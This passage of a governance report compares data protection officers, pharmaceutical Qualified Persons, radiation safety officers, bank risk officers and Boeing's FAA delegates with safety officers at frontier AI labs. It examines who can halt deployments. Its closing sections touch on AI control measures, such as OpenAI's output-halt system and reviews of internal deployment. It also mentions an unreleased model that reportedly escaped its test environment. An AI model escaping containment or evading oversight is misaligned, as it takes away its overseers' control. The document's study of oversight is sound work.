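The EDPS investigated for more than a year. The EDPS (2020) told members of parliament that the problem was structural, because member states were sending Europol large datasets that Europol could not easily process within the law. In September 2020 the EDPS admonished Europol, the first time it had used this power against any institution. Europol had two months to present a plan and six months to act, according to eucrim. The EDPS did not impose the ban that Drewer had feared. It considered a ban "not proportionate",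 according to Statewatch's *Europol unlawfully processing personal data of vast numbers of innocent people*.

The two sides then failed to agree on how long Europol could keep the data, according to The Record's *EU orders Europol to delete data on citizens*. In January 2022 the EDPS (2022) ordered Europol to delete datasets older than six months if it had not established whether the people in them had a link to crime.

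Less than six months later, the EU changed the law, letting Europol process large datasets and store much more personal data. The EDPS criticised the new rules on the day they were published, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor remains highly critical of Europol’s new rules*. BIRN reported that the amendments allowed Europol to sidestep the deletion order. Legislators are entitled to decide that the police need more data than the old law allowed, but the change also let Europol escape much of the order's effect.

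The technical problems took longer to fix. In 2021 Europol's deputy director told members of parliament that a new system would replace the network, in line with the EDPS's guidance (Ebner, 2021). In late 2023 the EDPS still could not always tell whether someone had opened or changed a particular piece of data. In February 2026 it announced that it would end its monitoring, although Europol had not implemented 15 of the EDPS's 150 recommendations. The EDPS described the open issues, which included core security safeguards, as of "particular importance".

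CORRECTIV also reports on a second system, known inside Europol as the "Pressure Cooker". IT staff warned in 2019 and 2022 that an operational unit was running it without proper controls. Former officials say Europol hid it from the EDPS for years. One of them described EDPS inspections as "a polite conversation" that depended on what the agency chose to show. If that is accurate, the EDPS could miss a system unless someone inside Europol told it where to look.

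Europol rejects this account. It told CORRECTIV that it had reported its systems to the EDPS transparently and had disclosed the forensic network in 2019 "in the interest of full transparency". It says that only authorised staff had access to the network, under a policy in force since 2012. It also says that "Pressure Cooker" was just an internal name for a system that complies with EU law. De Bolle, who left Europol in May 2026, declined an interview.

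### Twitter

Twitter is the only company among the three and in that respect the closest to a frontier lab, but the evidence of an objection is much weaker. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company in late October 2022 and quickly dismissed about 3,700 people worldwide. Two weeks later Damien Kieran, its chief privacy officer and DPO, resigned within hours of the heads of information security, compliance, and trust and safety. The Irish Times' *Twitter meets Irish data protection watchdog* gives no reason for his resignation and mentions no dispute over a particular product.

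Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead regulator for Twitter in the EU, read about the resignations in the press. On Friday 11 November it asked for a meeting, and it got one the following Monday. It wanted to know whether Twitter still had a DPO the regulator could contact, as the GDPR requires, and whether the company still made decisions about European users' data in Dublin.

The second question gave the regulator leverage. Under the "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company that makes these decisions in one EU country can deal mainly with that country's supervisory authority. If Musk was now making the decisions in the United States, Twitter could lose this advantage and have to answer to authorities throughout the EU.

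Twitter told the regulator that it would continue to make the decisions in Dublin, and it named Renato Monteiro as acting data protection officer. It did not immediately respond to press questions about the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Twitter Turmoil Sparks ‘Close’ Privacy Scrutiny in EU* (2022). The regulator said it was still in contact with the company.

Kieran's resignation from Twitter drew a quicker response than either of the internal warnings at the EU agencies. An empty post gives a regulator a reason to ask questions. But the regulator first asked who held the post and where the company made its decisions, and a company can answer both questions without changing a product. Twitter also lost someone who knew how its systems used personal data, and his successor had to start during mass dismissals.

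### The nearest thing to a success

Published cases in which a DPO's objection alone stopped a major project are hard to find. The closest example is a smaller change at Frontex. In early August 2021, two of the agency's units listed everything they wanted to do with data on suspects, including sending it to countries outside the EU and to international organisations. On 11 August, Perez replied that this would clearly violate the Frontex regulation. The rules that went to a vote in December allowed transfers only to Europol, Eurojust (the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and national law enforcement authorities.

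Perez's objection may not have been the only reason the idea was dropped. The legal unit could have reached the same conclusion, and the Commission also wanted Frontex to stay within its mandate. But she did raise the problem in writing at the planning stage.

She also won some changes to the wording, although Frontex had consulted her late. The October draft had limited her role to answering questions about an information system. The December version required the agency to involve the DPO "in a properly and timely manner" in all data protection issues, almost exactly as she had proposed.

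She was less successful in limiting the scope of the rules. Sexual orientation remained among the data that Frontex might need. She had also wanted "witness" to cover only people with information about a suspect, but the final definition included anyone who provided information about a cross-border crime.

The difference may lie in how precise the law was. The Frontex regulation lists who may receive the data, and a country outside the EU is not on the list. Sensitive data may be processed only when "strictly necessary", and managers could always argue that it was. If this explanation is right, a safety officer will find it easier to block a deployment that breaks a specific written limit than one that merely seems too risky. But one dispute is not much evidence for this.

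### The officer and the regulator compared

The two agencies reacted at very different speeds:

| Step | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontex's DPO gives her first opinion, October 2021 | Board adopts the rules | 11 weeks |
| EDPS criticises the rules, June 2022 | Frontex suspends them | Under 8 weeks |
| EDPS adopts its audit report, May 2023 | Frontex stops sharing data with Europol | 5 days |
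| Europol's DPO writes his note, early 2019 | Director informs the EDPS | 3 months at most |
| EDPS starts its inquiry, April 2019 | EDPS orders Europol to delete data | 33 months |
| EDPS orders deletion, January 2022 | New law lets Europol process large datasets | Under 6 months |

Frontex's regulator, the EDPS, achieved in weeks what the DPO had failed to achieve in months. Its June 2022 opinions were non-binding advice, like the DPO's. But the EDPS can follow up its advice with an order or take an agency to court, and Frontex's managers knew this. The audit report said that the EDPS might use its enforcement powers.

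The regulator still depended on the officers. The EDPS opened its Europol inquiry because De Bolle had passed on Drewer's findings, and it asked for Perez's opinion before writing its own. Drewer's note probably achieved more than any other step a DPO took in these cases, because it led management to report itself, though this required a willing director. Perez had consulted the EDPS informally before her first opinion, but it did not intervene before the board voted.

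The EDPS had less success at Europol, probably because Europol already depended so heavily on the system. Frontex could suspend rules that it had not yet started to use, and its transfers to Europol had covered fewer than 1,900 people a year. Europol could not switch off a system that held nearly all its data, and the EDPS did not try to make it do so. A regulator may face the same difficulty with an AI model that many customers already rely on. An objection is therefore likely to have more effect before deployment than after, even if a regulator supports the officer.

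Protection against dismissal does not explain the difference between the two agencies. Both DPOs had the strong protection that EU institutions must provide, and neither appears to have lost the post because of the dispute. Perez was still DPO in July 2022, and Drewer remains in office. Their protection may have helped them write so bluntly, but it did not oblige anyone to follow their advice.

New leadership may have mattered as much as the regulator. De Bolle had recently arrived at Europol, and Leggeri had just left Frontex. At Twitter, the DPO left after the new owner arrived. There are too few cases to separate the two effects.

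### Why failures are easier to find

These cases almost certainly make DPOs look less effective than they are. When a DPO persuades a team to drop a plan, there is usually no breach for a regulator to investigate and no angry insider to contact a journalist. The organisation has no reason to announce that it once considered something unlawful, and the DPO has a duty of secrecy. Perez's success over transfers outside the EU became public only because journalists requested documents about her failures.

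If failed objections become public more often than successful ones, the known cases will overstate the failure rate. Suppose DPOs seriously object to 100 projects and succeed in half of them. If one failure in ten becomes public but only one success in a hundred, outsiders will on average hear of five failures and half a success. More than 90% of the known cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 50%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a few leaked disputes are compatible with the survey finding that most organisations usually follow their DPO's advice.

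Many failures also remain hidden. Journalists could request the Frontex and Europol documents because EU institutions are subject to freedom of information rules, which don't apply to private companies. Even at Europol, the full text of Drewer's warning took about seven years to become public. A company's DPO who loses an argument and keeps quiet will leave no public trace. The three cases therefore show how an organisation can sideline an officer and what a regulator can add, but not how often officers fail.

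Outsiders will have the same problem with frontier labs, because they are more likely to hear about a safety officer who resigned in protest than about one who persuaded the company to delay a model. A lab that wants credit for listening to its officer would have to publish examples of deployments it changed or cancelled on the officer's advice, and let someone outside the company check them against the original plans.

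## Do internal officers with a legal power to stop work use it?

Nobody seems to publish figures on how often internal officers use a legal power to stop work, and the indirect evidence is mixed. DPOs can only advise, so their record can't show what happens when an officer can block a project. Four other posts are closer comparisons. In Europe, a company can't sell a batch of medicine until an officer called the Qualified Person (QP) has certified it. US medical facilities that use radioactive material must let their radiation safety officer stop unsafe work. Some banks give their chief risk officer (CRO) a veto. At Boeing, employees approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

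| Post | What halts the work | Who can overrule the officer | Standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Officer does not sign | No manager, though another QP might sign | The product's licence and factory rules | Medicines regulator and professional body |
| Radiation safety officer | Officer orders a stop | Probably senior management | Radiation rules and the officer's view of what is unsafe | Federal or state radiation regulator |
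| Bank chief risk officer | A veto, where the bank grants one | Chief executive or board | Limits that the bank sets itself | Bank supervisor |
| Boeing delegate | Delegate does not sign | The regulator, and the company through pressure | Aviation safety rules | Federal Aviation Administration |

### The Qualified Person in medicine

The post of Qualified Person (QP) dates from 1975, according to the *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which the Royal Society of Biology maintains with two other British professional bodies. Article 48 of the EU's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every licensed manufacturer of medicines to have at least one QP available at all times. Britain kept the post after leaving the EU.

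Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, a qualified person (QP) must certify that the company made and checked it in line with national law, good manufacturing practice (the quality rules for medicine factories) and the product's marketing authorisation, or licence. The QP then records the certification in a register, as ECA Academy's *What are the Tasks and Functions of the Qualified Person (QP)?* explains. Colleagues can carry out the tests, but the QP remains responsible for making sure they were done. The batch can't be sold until the QP signs, whereas a project goes ahead if a data protection officer says nothing.

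Unlike a DPO, the QP is also personally liable. Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* describes this as a major difference from US law, which has no such post. Under the British code, a QP who certifies a batch without making sure the necessary checks were done commits professional misconduct, even if unintentionally. The professional body can strike the QP off its register, and the regulator can suspend the QP or remove the QP's name from the manufacturer's licence. The code advises every QP to have indemnity insurance.

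These penalties are all for wrongly approving a batch. The code lists none for refusing a batch that turns out to have been fine, and it requires the QP to refuse when they lack the experience to judge a product. Suppose a factory has lost part of the test record for a batch worth €200,000. The company loses money if the QP refuses to sign, but the QP could lose the right to practise by signing. An employer can still treat a QP badly for refusing too often, so the penalties offset the employer's pressure without removing it.

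The profession evidently expects such pressure. The code lets a QP facing "undue pressures" ask the professional body for confidential advice, preferably after telling the employer, and the body will put the QP in touch with an experienced colleague. QPs owe duties to patients and the regulator as well as to their employer, and they may consult an inspector outside normal inspections. None of this shows how often managers pressure QPs or how often QPs give in.

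The best available evidence on what QPs would do in a hard case is a survey by the European QP Association, which wrote to almost 1,800 members and received 413 replies. The survey asked about a batch whose supply chain included a site that inspectors had formally declared non-compliant with good manufacturing practice. ECA Academy's *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* reports that 44% would be prepared to certify such a batch to avoid a shortage. The share rose to 60% if the medicine was critical, meaning that patients could suffer severe harm without it and had no good alternative.

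Withholding a medicine can also kill people, so this doesn't necessarily show weak resolve. More than 90% of respondents also thought they would have to contact the authorities before certifying, while only about half of the DPOs in the CEDPO survey would report it to the regulator if someone compromised their independence. The comparison is loose, because a QP who asks about a shortage isn't accusing the employer of anything, but it suggests that contact with the regulator is a more ordinary part of a QP's job. The QPs' answers are also about a hypothetical case, and fewer than a quarter of the members replied.

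A company can get around its QP by breaking the law. ECA Academy's *Batch Release without a QP* reports that Spanish inspectors found a manufacturer that had released products without its QP, and that their finding went into a public EU database. Selling an uncertified batch breaks the rule even if the medicine is safe, so an inspector has much less to prove than a regulator does when a company overrides its DPO. Overriding a DPO may be lawful if the regulator would have disagreed with the DPO.

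There are also lawful ways to weaken the check. A company with several QPs could give a doubtful batch to the most lenient one. The British code says QPs who disagree should discuss it among themselves and then take serious differences to senior management, which returns the question to the people who want to sell the product. It adds that a worried QP may want to contact the professional body or the regulator. Article 48 also lets the holder of the manufacturing licence serve as QP if qualified, which would be an obvious conflict of interests under the GDPR.

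The EU is replacing the 2001 directive with new pharmaceutical legislation that enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Many of the new provisions have a 24-month transition period, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), so the existing rules on QPs will probably apply for some time.

### The radiation safety officer

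Hospitals and clinics in the United States need a licence to treat patients with radioactive material. A federal rule, 10 CFR 35.24, requires each licensee's management to appoint a radiation safety officer. Management must give the officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify safety problems, start or recommend corrective action, stop unsafe operations, and verify that the corrections happened (FindLaw, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*).

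State regulators publish model letters for giving a hospital's radiation safety officer the power to stop work. In the Arkansas Department of Health's *Delegation of Radiation Safety Officer Authority*, the chief executive gives the officer the power to stop unsafe activities and to bar employees who don't meet the requirements from using radioactive material. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Delegation of authority* grants much the same powers, including the power to shut down operations "where justified to maintain radiation safety". A technician or doctor who receives such an order can therefore look up whether the officer has the right to give it.

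The rule is less clear about what happens if the chief executive disagrees with the officer. Management grants the power and appoints the officer, and the paragraph on stopping operations has no procedure for disputes. A chief executive could presumably tell staff to resume work. But the hospital would then risk breaching the rule, because an officer whose orders management cancels doesn't have "sufficient authority" to stop anything. Like a DPO, the officer therefore depends on the regulator hearing about the dispute and taking the officer's side.

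Under this standard, it is easy to check whether an employee has the training the rules require, but deciding whether an operation is "unsafe" can take judgement, especially before anything has gone wrong.

Counts of how often these officers stop work are hard to find, as are counts of how often regulators penalise a hospital for denying them the power. One reason may be the record-keeping rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, requires hospitals to keep a signed copy of the officer's authority and of the officer's agreement to take on the role for as long as they hold the licence, and to keep records of management's approvals for five years (NRC 2024). But the record-keeping duty in 10 CFR 35.24 doesn't cover its paragraph on stopping unsafe operations. An inspector can therefore see that the officer had the power on paper but may have no log of when the officer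 used it or who objected.

Few stoppages could mean that the power works, because doctors follow the rules when they know the officer can stop their work. They could equally mean that officers are reluctant to interrupt treatment. The section was already in the 2011 edition of the federal code (GPO, 2011), so it is good evidence that a stop authority can be part of ordinary regulation for decades without causing obvious trouble, but no evidence that the power prevents accidents.

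### Chief risk officers and bank risk

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) is responsible for the risks of the whole bank, rather than those of a single trading desk or loan department. Of the four posts, the CRO has been the subject of the best statistical research, because listed banks publish data on their management and their share prices give some indication of their risk. But this research measures how important the officer is within the bank, not whether the officer ever blocked anything.

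The most influential study found that banks with strong risk management took less extreme risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. They scored each bank for each year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
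- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six measures into one index using a statistical method called principal component analysis. The pay figures are approximate because companies only have to publish the pay of their five best-paid executives. Where the CRO wasn't among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth.

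The study's main measure of risk, which it calls tail risk, was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. This averaged 4.7% across banks. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had a tail risk 5.4% lower the following year, which would reduce a loss of 4.7% to about 4.4%. When each bank was compared only with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, which would reduce the loss to about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

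These results fit the view that a powerful risk officer restrains traders and executives, but a cautious bank may choose both low risks and a strong risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for the second explanation. Banks that suffered heavy losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that attitudes to risk are deep-rooted. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not of a changing one. They therefore also predicted each bank's index from how much the indexes of other banks of similar size had risen after 1998, and found the same pattern. They concluded that changing attitudes couldn't explain the whole result, but that both explanations probably mattered and were very hard to separate.

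The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stricter test. It required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a CRO. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes two comparisons. The first compared banks that the law forced to add a risk committee or a chief risk officer with banks that already had them, before and after the change. The second compared banks just above the size threshold with banks just below it. Across 120 versions of the analysis, which used five measures of risk, the committee or officer was linked to significantly lower risk in 3% and significantly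 higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. If the tests used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, which is close to the 3% that showed lower risk.

The evidence is thinner for CROs than for committees. Too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to use the second approach, so the finding on CROs comes only from the first. A CRO may also have reduced some risks even if the bank's total risk didn't change, since a bank that trusts its risk controls may take on more risk elsewhere.

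The two studies can both be right. Dodd-Frank required banks to create a post, and a reluctant bank could comply by appointing someone with little influence. Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measured influence. In their sample, the share of banks with a CRO rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% in 2008, but in 2009 the CRO was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. A third study, *Risk governance* from Cranfield University, links US banks' performance and tail risk to whether the board works with a defined "risk appetite", or limit on the risks it will accept, but that too is an association. The safest reading is that requiring a bank to have a CRO does little by itself, and that nobody has shown whether giving the CRO more power would cause the bank to take less risk.

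Vetoes are even rarer in the data. Risk.net's 2026 survey of 52 banks, *Enterprise Risk*, found that formal veto rights for enterprise risk teams were concentrated among the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. The survey also found that these teams were less involved in the decisions where a veto would matter most. While 72% of respondents said that risk appetite was fully part of business planning, only 50% said it was fully part of launching new products or services. Each bank also sets its own risk appetite, and four in five had exceeded it in the past year.

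Some practitioners think a veto is the wrong tool. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former chief risk officer (CRO), told Banking Dive that according to current thinking "the CRO should lead by influence, not by authority". He recalled that after he had built credibility at his own bank, managers often reached his conclusion before he had to insist. This is plausible, and a CRO who constantly blocks deals may stop hearing about them. But influence depends on managers listening, and the cases that matter most are those in which they don't. Having a veto may also give an officer more influence, even if nobody has used it for years, because everyone knows it is available.

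James Lam, another former CRO, focused instead on the officer's independence. When he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive couldn't hire or fire the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval. A bank can also lose the check simply by leaving the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for much of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023, though it had other serious weaknesses and a CRO might not have saved it.

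### Boeing's delegates

Boeing's experience is the clearest warning that a required signature may not be enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a unit of about 1,400 Boeing employees make safety decisions on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to be independent of the company while they do this work. They apply the FAA's rules with its authority, so on paper they have more power than any data protection officer.

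Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Aviación al Día's *FAA probing whether Boeing employees being pressured* (2021) reports that investigations found Boeing employees had approved the final design of the flight control system implicated in the crashes after a redesign had made it much riskier. These employees had delegated authority to withhold approval but did not use it.

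There were signs of pressure before the crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* covers a 2016 survey on undue pressure, from a year before the aircraft entered service, in its chapter on production pressure. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on delegates, in June 2019 and March 2020. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties for safety violations that included such pressure.

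The problem continued after the crashes. When the FAA interviewed 32 of the 1,400 delegates in 2021, 11 raised concerns, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. Boeing's own surveys reached many more delegates. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that 60% of recipients answered the 2019 survey, double the low end of the usual range for such surveys. Boeing didn't release the full results, so outsiders can't tell how many delegates felt pressure or whether the pressure changed what they signed.

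The approval may also have resulted from missing information, not just pressure. The House Transportation Committee also blamed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing’s engineers" and a lack of transparency by management, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). A delegate who doesn't know that a redesign has made a system more dangerous has no reason to refuse it. DPOs likewise can't object to what nobody tells them, and a veto doesn't solve this problem.

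Delegates could not rely on the regulator to back them either. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A delegate who expected to lose an argument at both Boeing and the FAA would have had little reason to start it.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, and Boeing changed how it manages the delegates. An expert panel credited Boeing with a change that had "decreased opportunities for interference", The Air Current reported. At a Senate hearing on the panel's findings, Maria Cantwell agreed that there was less opportunity for retaliation but said interference was still occurring (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2024)). The reform seems to have helped, but it hadn't solved the problem years after the crashes.

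### When officers are likely to use the power

A required signature is probably better than a right to order a stop. An officer who orders a stop has to take the initiative and is visibly the cause of the delay. When a signature is required, the project team has to show that everything is in order before the officer signs. The requirement also creates a record, because an inspector can check whether every batch has a certificate. But Boeing's delegates also had to sign, so other conditions must matter.

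One is a precise standard. If a product's licence allows 0.5% of an impurity and the batch contains 0.8%, a manager has little basis for arguing that it should be released. The Boeing delegates, by contrast, had to judge a complex new system partly using the company's own assumptions, and a CRO often has to judge a forecast. Frontex's DPO had her clearest success where the law listed exactly who could receive the data.

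Officers also apply a rule less strictly when a refusal would do a lot of damage. When a QP rejects a batch, the company usually loses that batch, while a Boeing delegate who rejected a central system could have delayed an entire aircraft. In the survey, more QPs said they would certify a doubtful batch when the medicine was critical, though their reason was concern for patients rather than profit.

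An officer also needs something to lose by approving, and someone outside the company who will support a refusal. Bodies that the employer doesn't control can take away a QP's right to practise, and a QP can call an inspector for advice. Boeing's delegates, by contrast, acted for a regulator that sometimes sided with Boeing against the regulator's own staff. But personal liability also encourages officers to refuse whenever they are in doubt, which is tolerable for a batch of tablets but a bigger problem when delay itself harms people.

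The four professions differ in many other ways, and the QP has most of the conditions at once, so comparing them can't establish which condition leads officers to use their power. There is also no proof that QPs refuse unsafe batches more often than Boeing's delegates refused unsafe designs, because nobody has counted either. Only the Dodd-Frank study was well designed to identify cause and effect, and it tested the effect of requiring banks to have a risk officer, not of letting that officer block anything.

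Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Medicines regulators could require manufacturers to report each batch that a Qualified Person (QP) declined to certify, the reason, and what happened to the batch. Radiation regulators could ask for a log of stoppages. If officers who refused kept their jobs, and later tests showed that most of the rejected batches were defective, the case for giving officers the power to stop work would be much stronger. Comparing recalls in Europe with those in the United States, which has no QP, would be less convincing because the two also inspect factories differently.

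Releasing a frontier model is more like approving an aircraft than releasing a batch of medicine. A lab makes few such decisions, each is worth a lot of money, and the officer would often have to judge a new system on evidence from its developers. A safety officer whose signature the lab needed would therefore probably face pressure like that on Boeing's delegates, and would be most likely to refuse to sign when a written limit had clearly been crossed and an outside regulator was ready to back the refusal.

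## What can safety officers at frontier labs stop today?

On paper, Anthropic has one of the strongest internal checks at any frontier lab, because a named officer must approve deployments together with the chief executive. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations that management can reject. Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Even so, OpenAI twice halted some of its most important training in 2026, which no one would have expected from the record of data protection officers.

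### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. This version, which took effect on 8 July, creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member with much wider duties than a DPO. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and oversees the resources for carrying out the policy. The RSO also interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations.

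Anthropic's own experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues review the draft for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the RSO then read the draft and the comments and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the board's members. Including the comments improves on what happened at Frontex, where the invitation to vote gave the board only the dates of the DPO's opinions.

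If the RSO refuses to approve a deployment, Anthropic apparently can't go ahead without breaking its own policy, so the RSO comes close to having the power to stop a deployment. But the policy's governance rules contain no procedure for handling a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. They also give the RSO no fixed term, no special protection against dismissal and no freedom from instructions. A chief executive who failed to persuade the RSO might appoint another one.

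The rules are stricter when Anthropic argues that a model is acceptable because rivals already create similar risks. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. For example, the chief executive and the RSO might conclude that releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons adds little danger because a competitor's model already offers nearly as much help. Anthropic's strongest check therefore applies where management could most easily talk an officer out of an objection. The check is weakened because someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy.

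Anthropic's policy covers internal use, but some of the review it requires happens after use has begun. A Risk Report must include a model that only Anthropic's staff use if it could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk. The next report must discuss whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable.

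Until February 2026, the RSO could cite a firmer rule. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In the current policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one.

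The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The argument about rivals is serious, and an RSO might agree with it. But the change removed the kind of written limit that helped Frontex's DPO block data transfers outside the EU. An RSO who wants to stop a launch may now have to win an argument about what competitors are doing.

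### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

This is close to a DPO's position, with a board committee in place of the regulator. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee can do so only if it learns of a dispute in time, so the group's access to it matters. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing management's power to override the group.

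The framework sets two main levels of danger. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document written with Californian and EU law in mind. In some cases it covers models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model evades human oversight.

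In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment closes an important gap, because a capable model can do harm inside a lab long before the public sees it.

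OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft.

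A safety case is much like the GDPR's impact assessment and could fail in the same way. Most of the professionals in noyb's 2025 survey said that risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. OpenAI's reviews will give safety staff more power than a DPO has only if management can't approve a model that fails one.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails itself. This speed is useful to a safety officer only if the officer has the authority to make that decision.

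| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts | Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards |
| To whom they report | Chief executive and RSO | Management |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Management |
| Who can overrule | Board; in some cases the board and the Trust must approve first | Management can reject the group's advice; the board and its committee can delay a release |
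| Is internal use covered? | Yes, for models that pose much greater risks, partly in hindsight | Yes, with a review before staff use since November 2026 |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other three companies published in 2025 left the decision to groups or managers inside each company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company made a model with dangerous capabilities generally available. The September 2025 version extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* gave senior decision-makers the final say. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* provided for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers such as weapons or loss of control.

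A risk owner at xAI would come closest to a single safety officer, but responsibility for a risk does not necessarily include the power to stop a launch. Labs' safety frameworks also go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### Resources

The DPO record predicted that safety staff would run short of resources, and in the best-known case the shortage was worse than that record suggested. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to this amount and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI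 then dissolved the team.

Unlike most DPOs, the Superalignment team had a specific figure for the resources it was promised, but this made little difference. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team received, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. A number in a policy is therefore probably not enough unless someone audits it.

Lack of time seems to be a problem too. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained after leaving that the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

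In August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment, OpenAI moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. eWeek mentions 20% extra computing power for monitoring. But management can spend more on monitoring without giving safety officers more control. Figures on the staff and computing power that safety officers control are hard to find, so nobody can compare labs the way the surveys compared DPOs' employers.

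### Dismissal

The DPO record suggested that a lab would rarely admit to dismissing safety staff for objecting, and would usually give another reason. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, which fits this pattern, but it isn't clear whether the reason it gave was the real one.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They described their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third internal council. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases, and lost her job the same week OpenAI published its guidelines on them. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the investigation of the model's escape. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) highlighted that connection.

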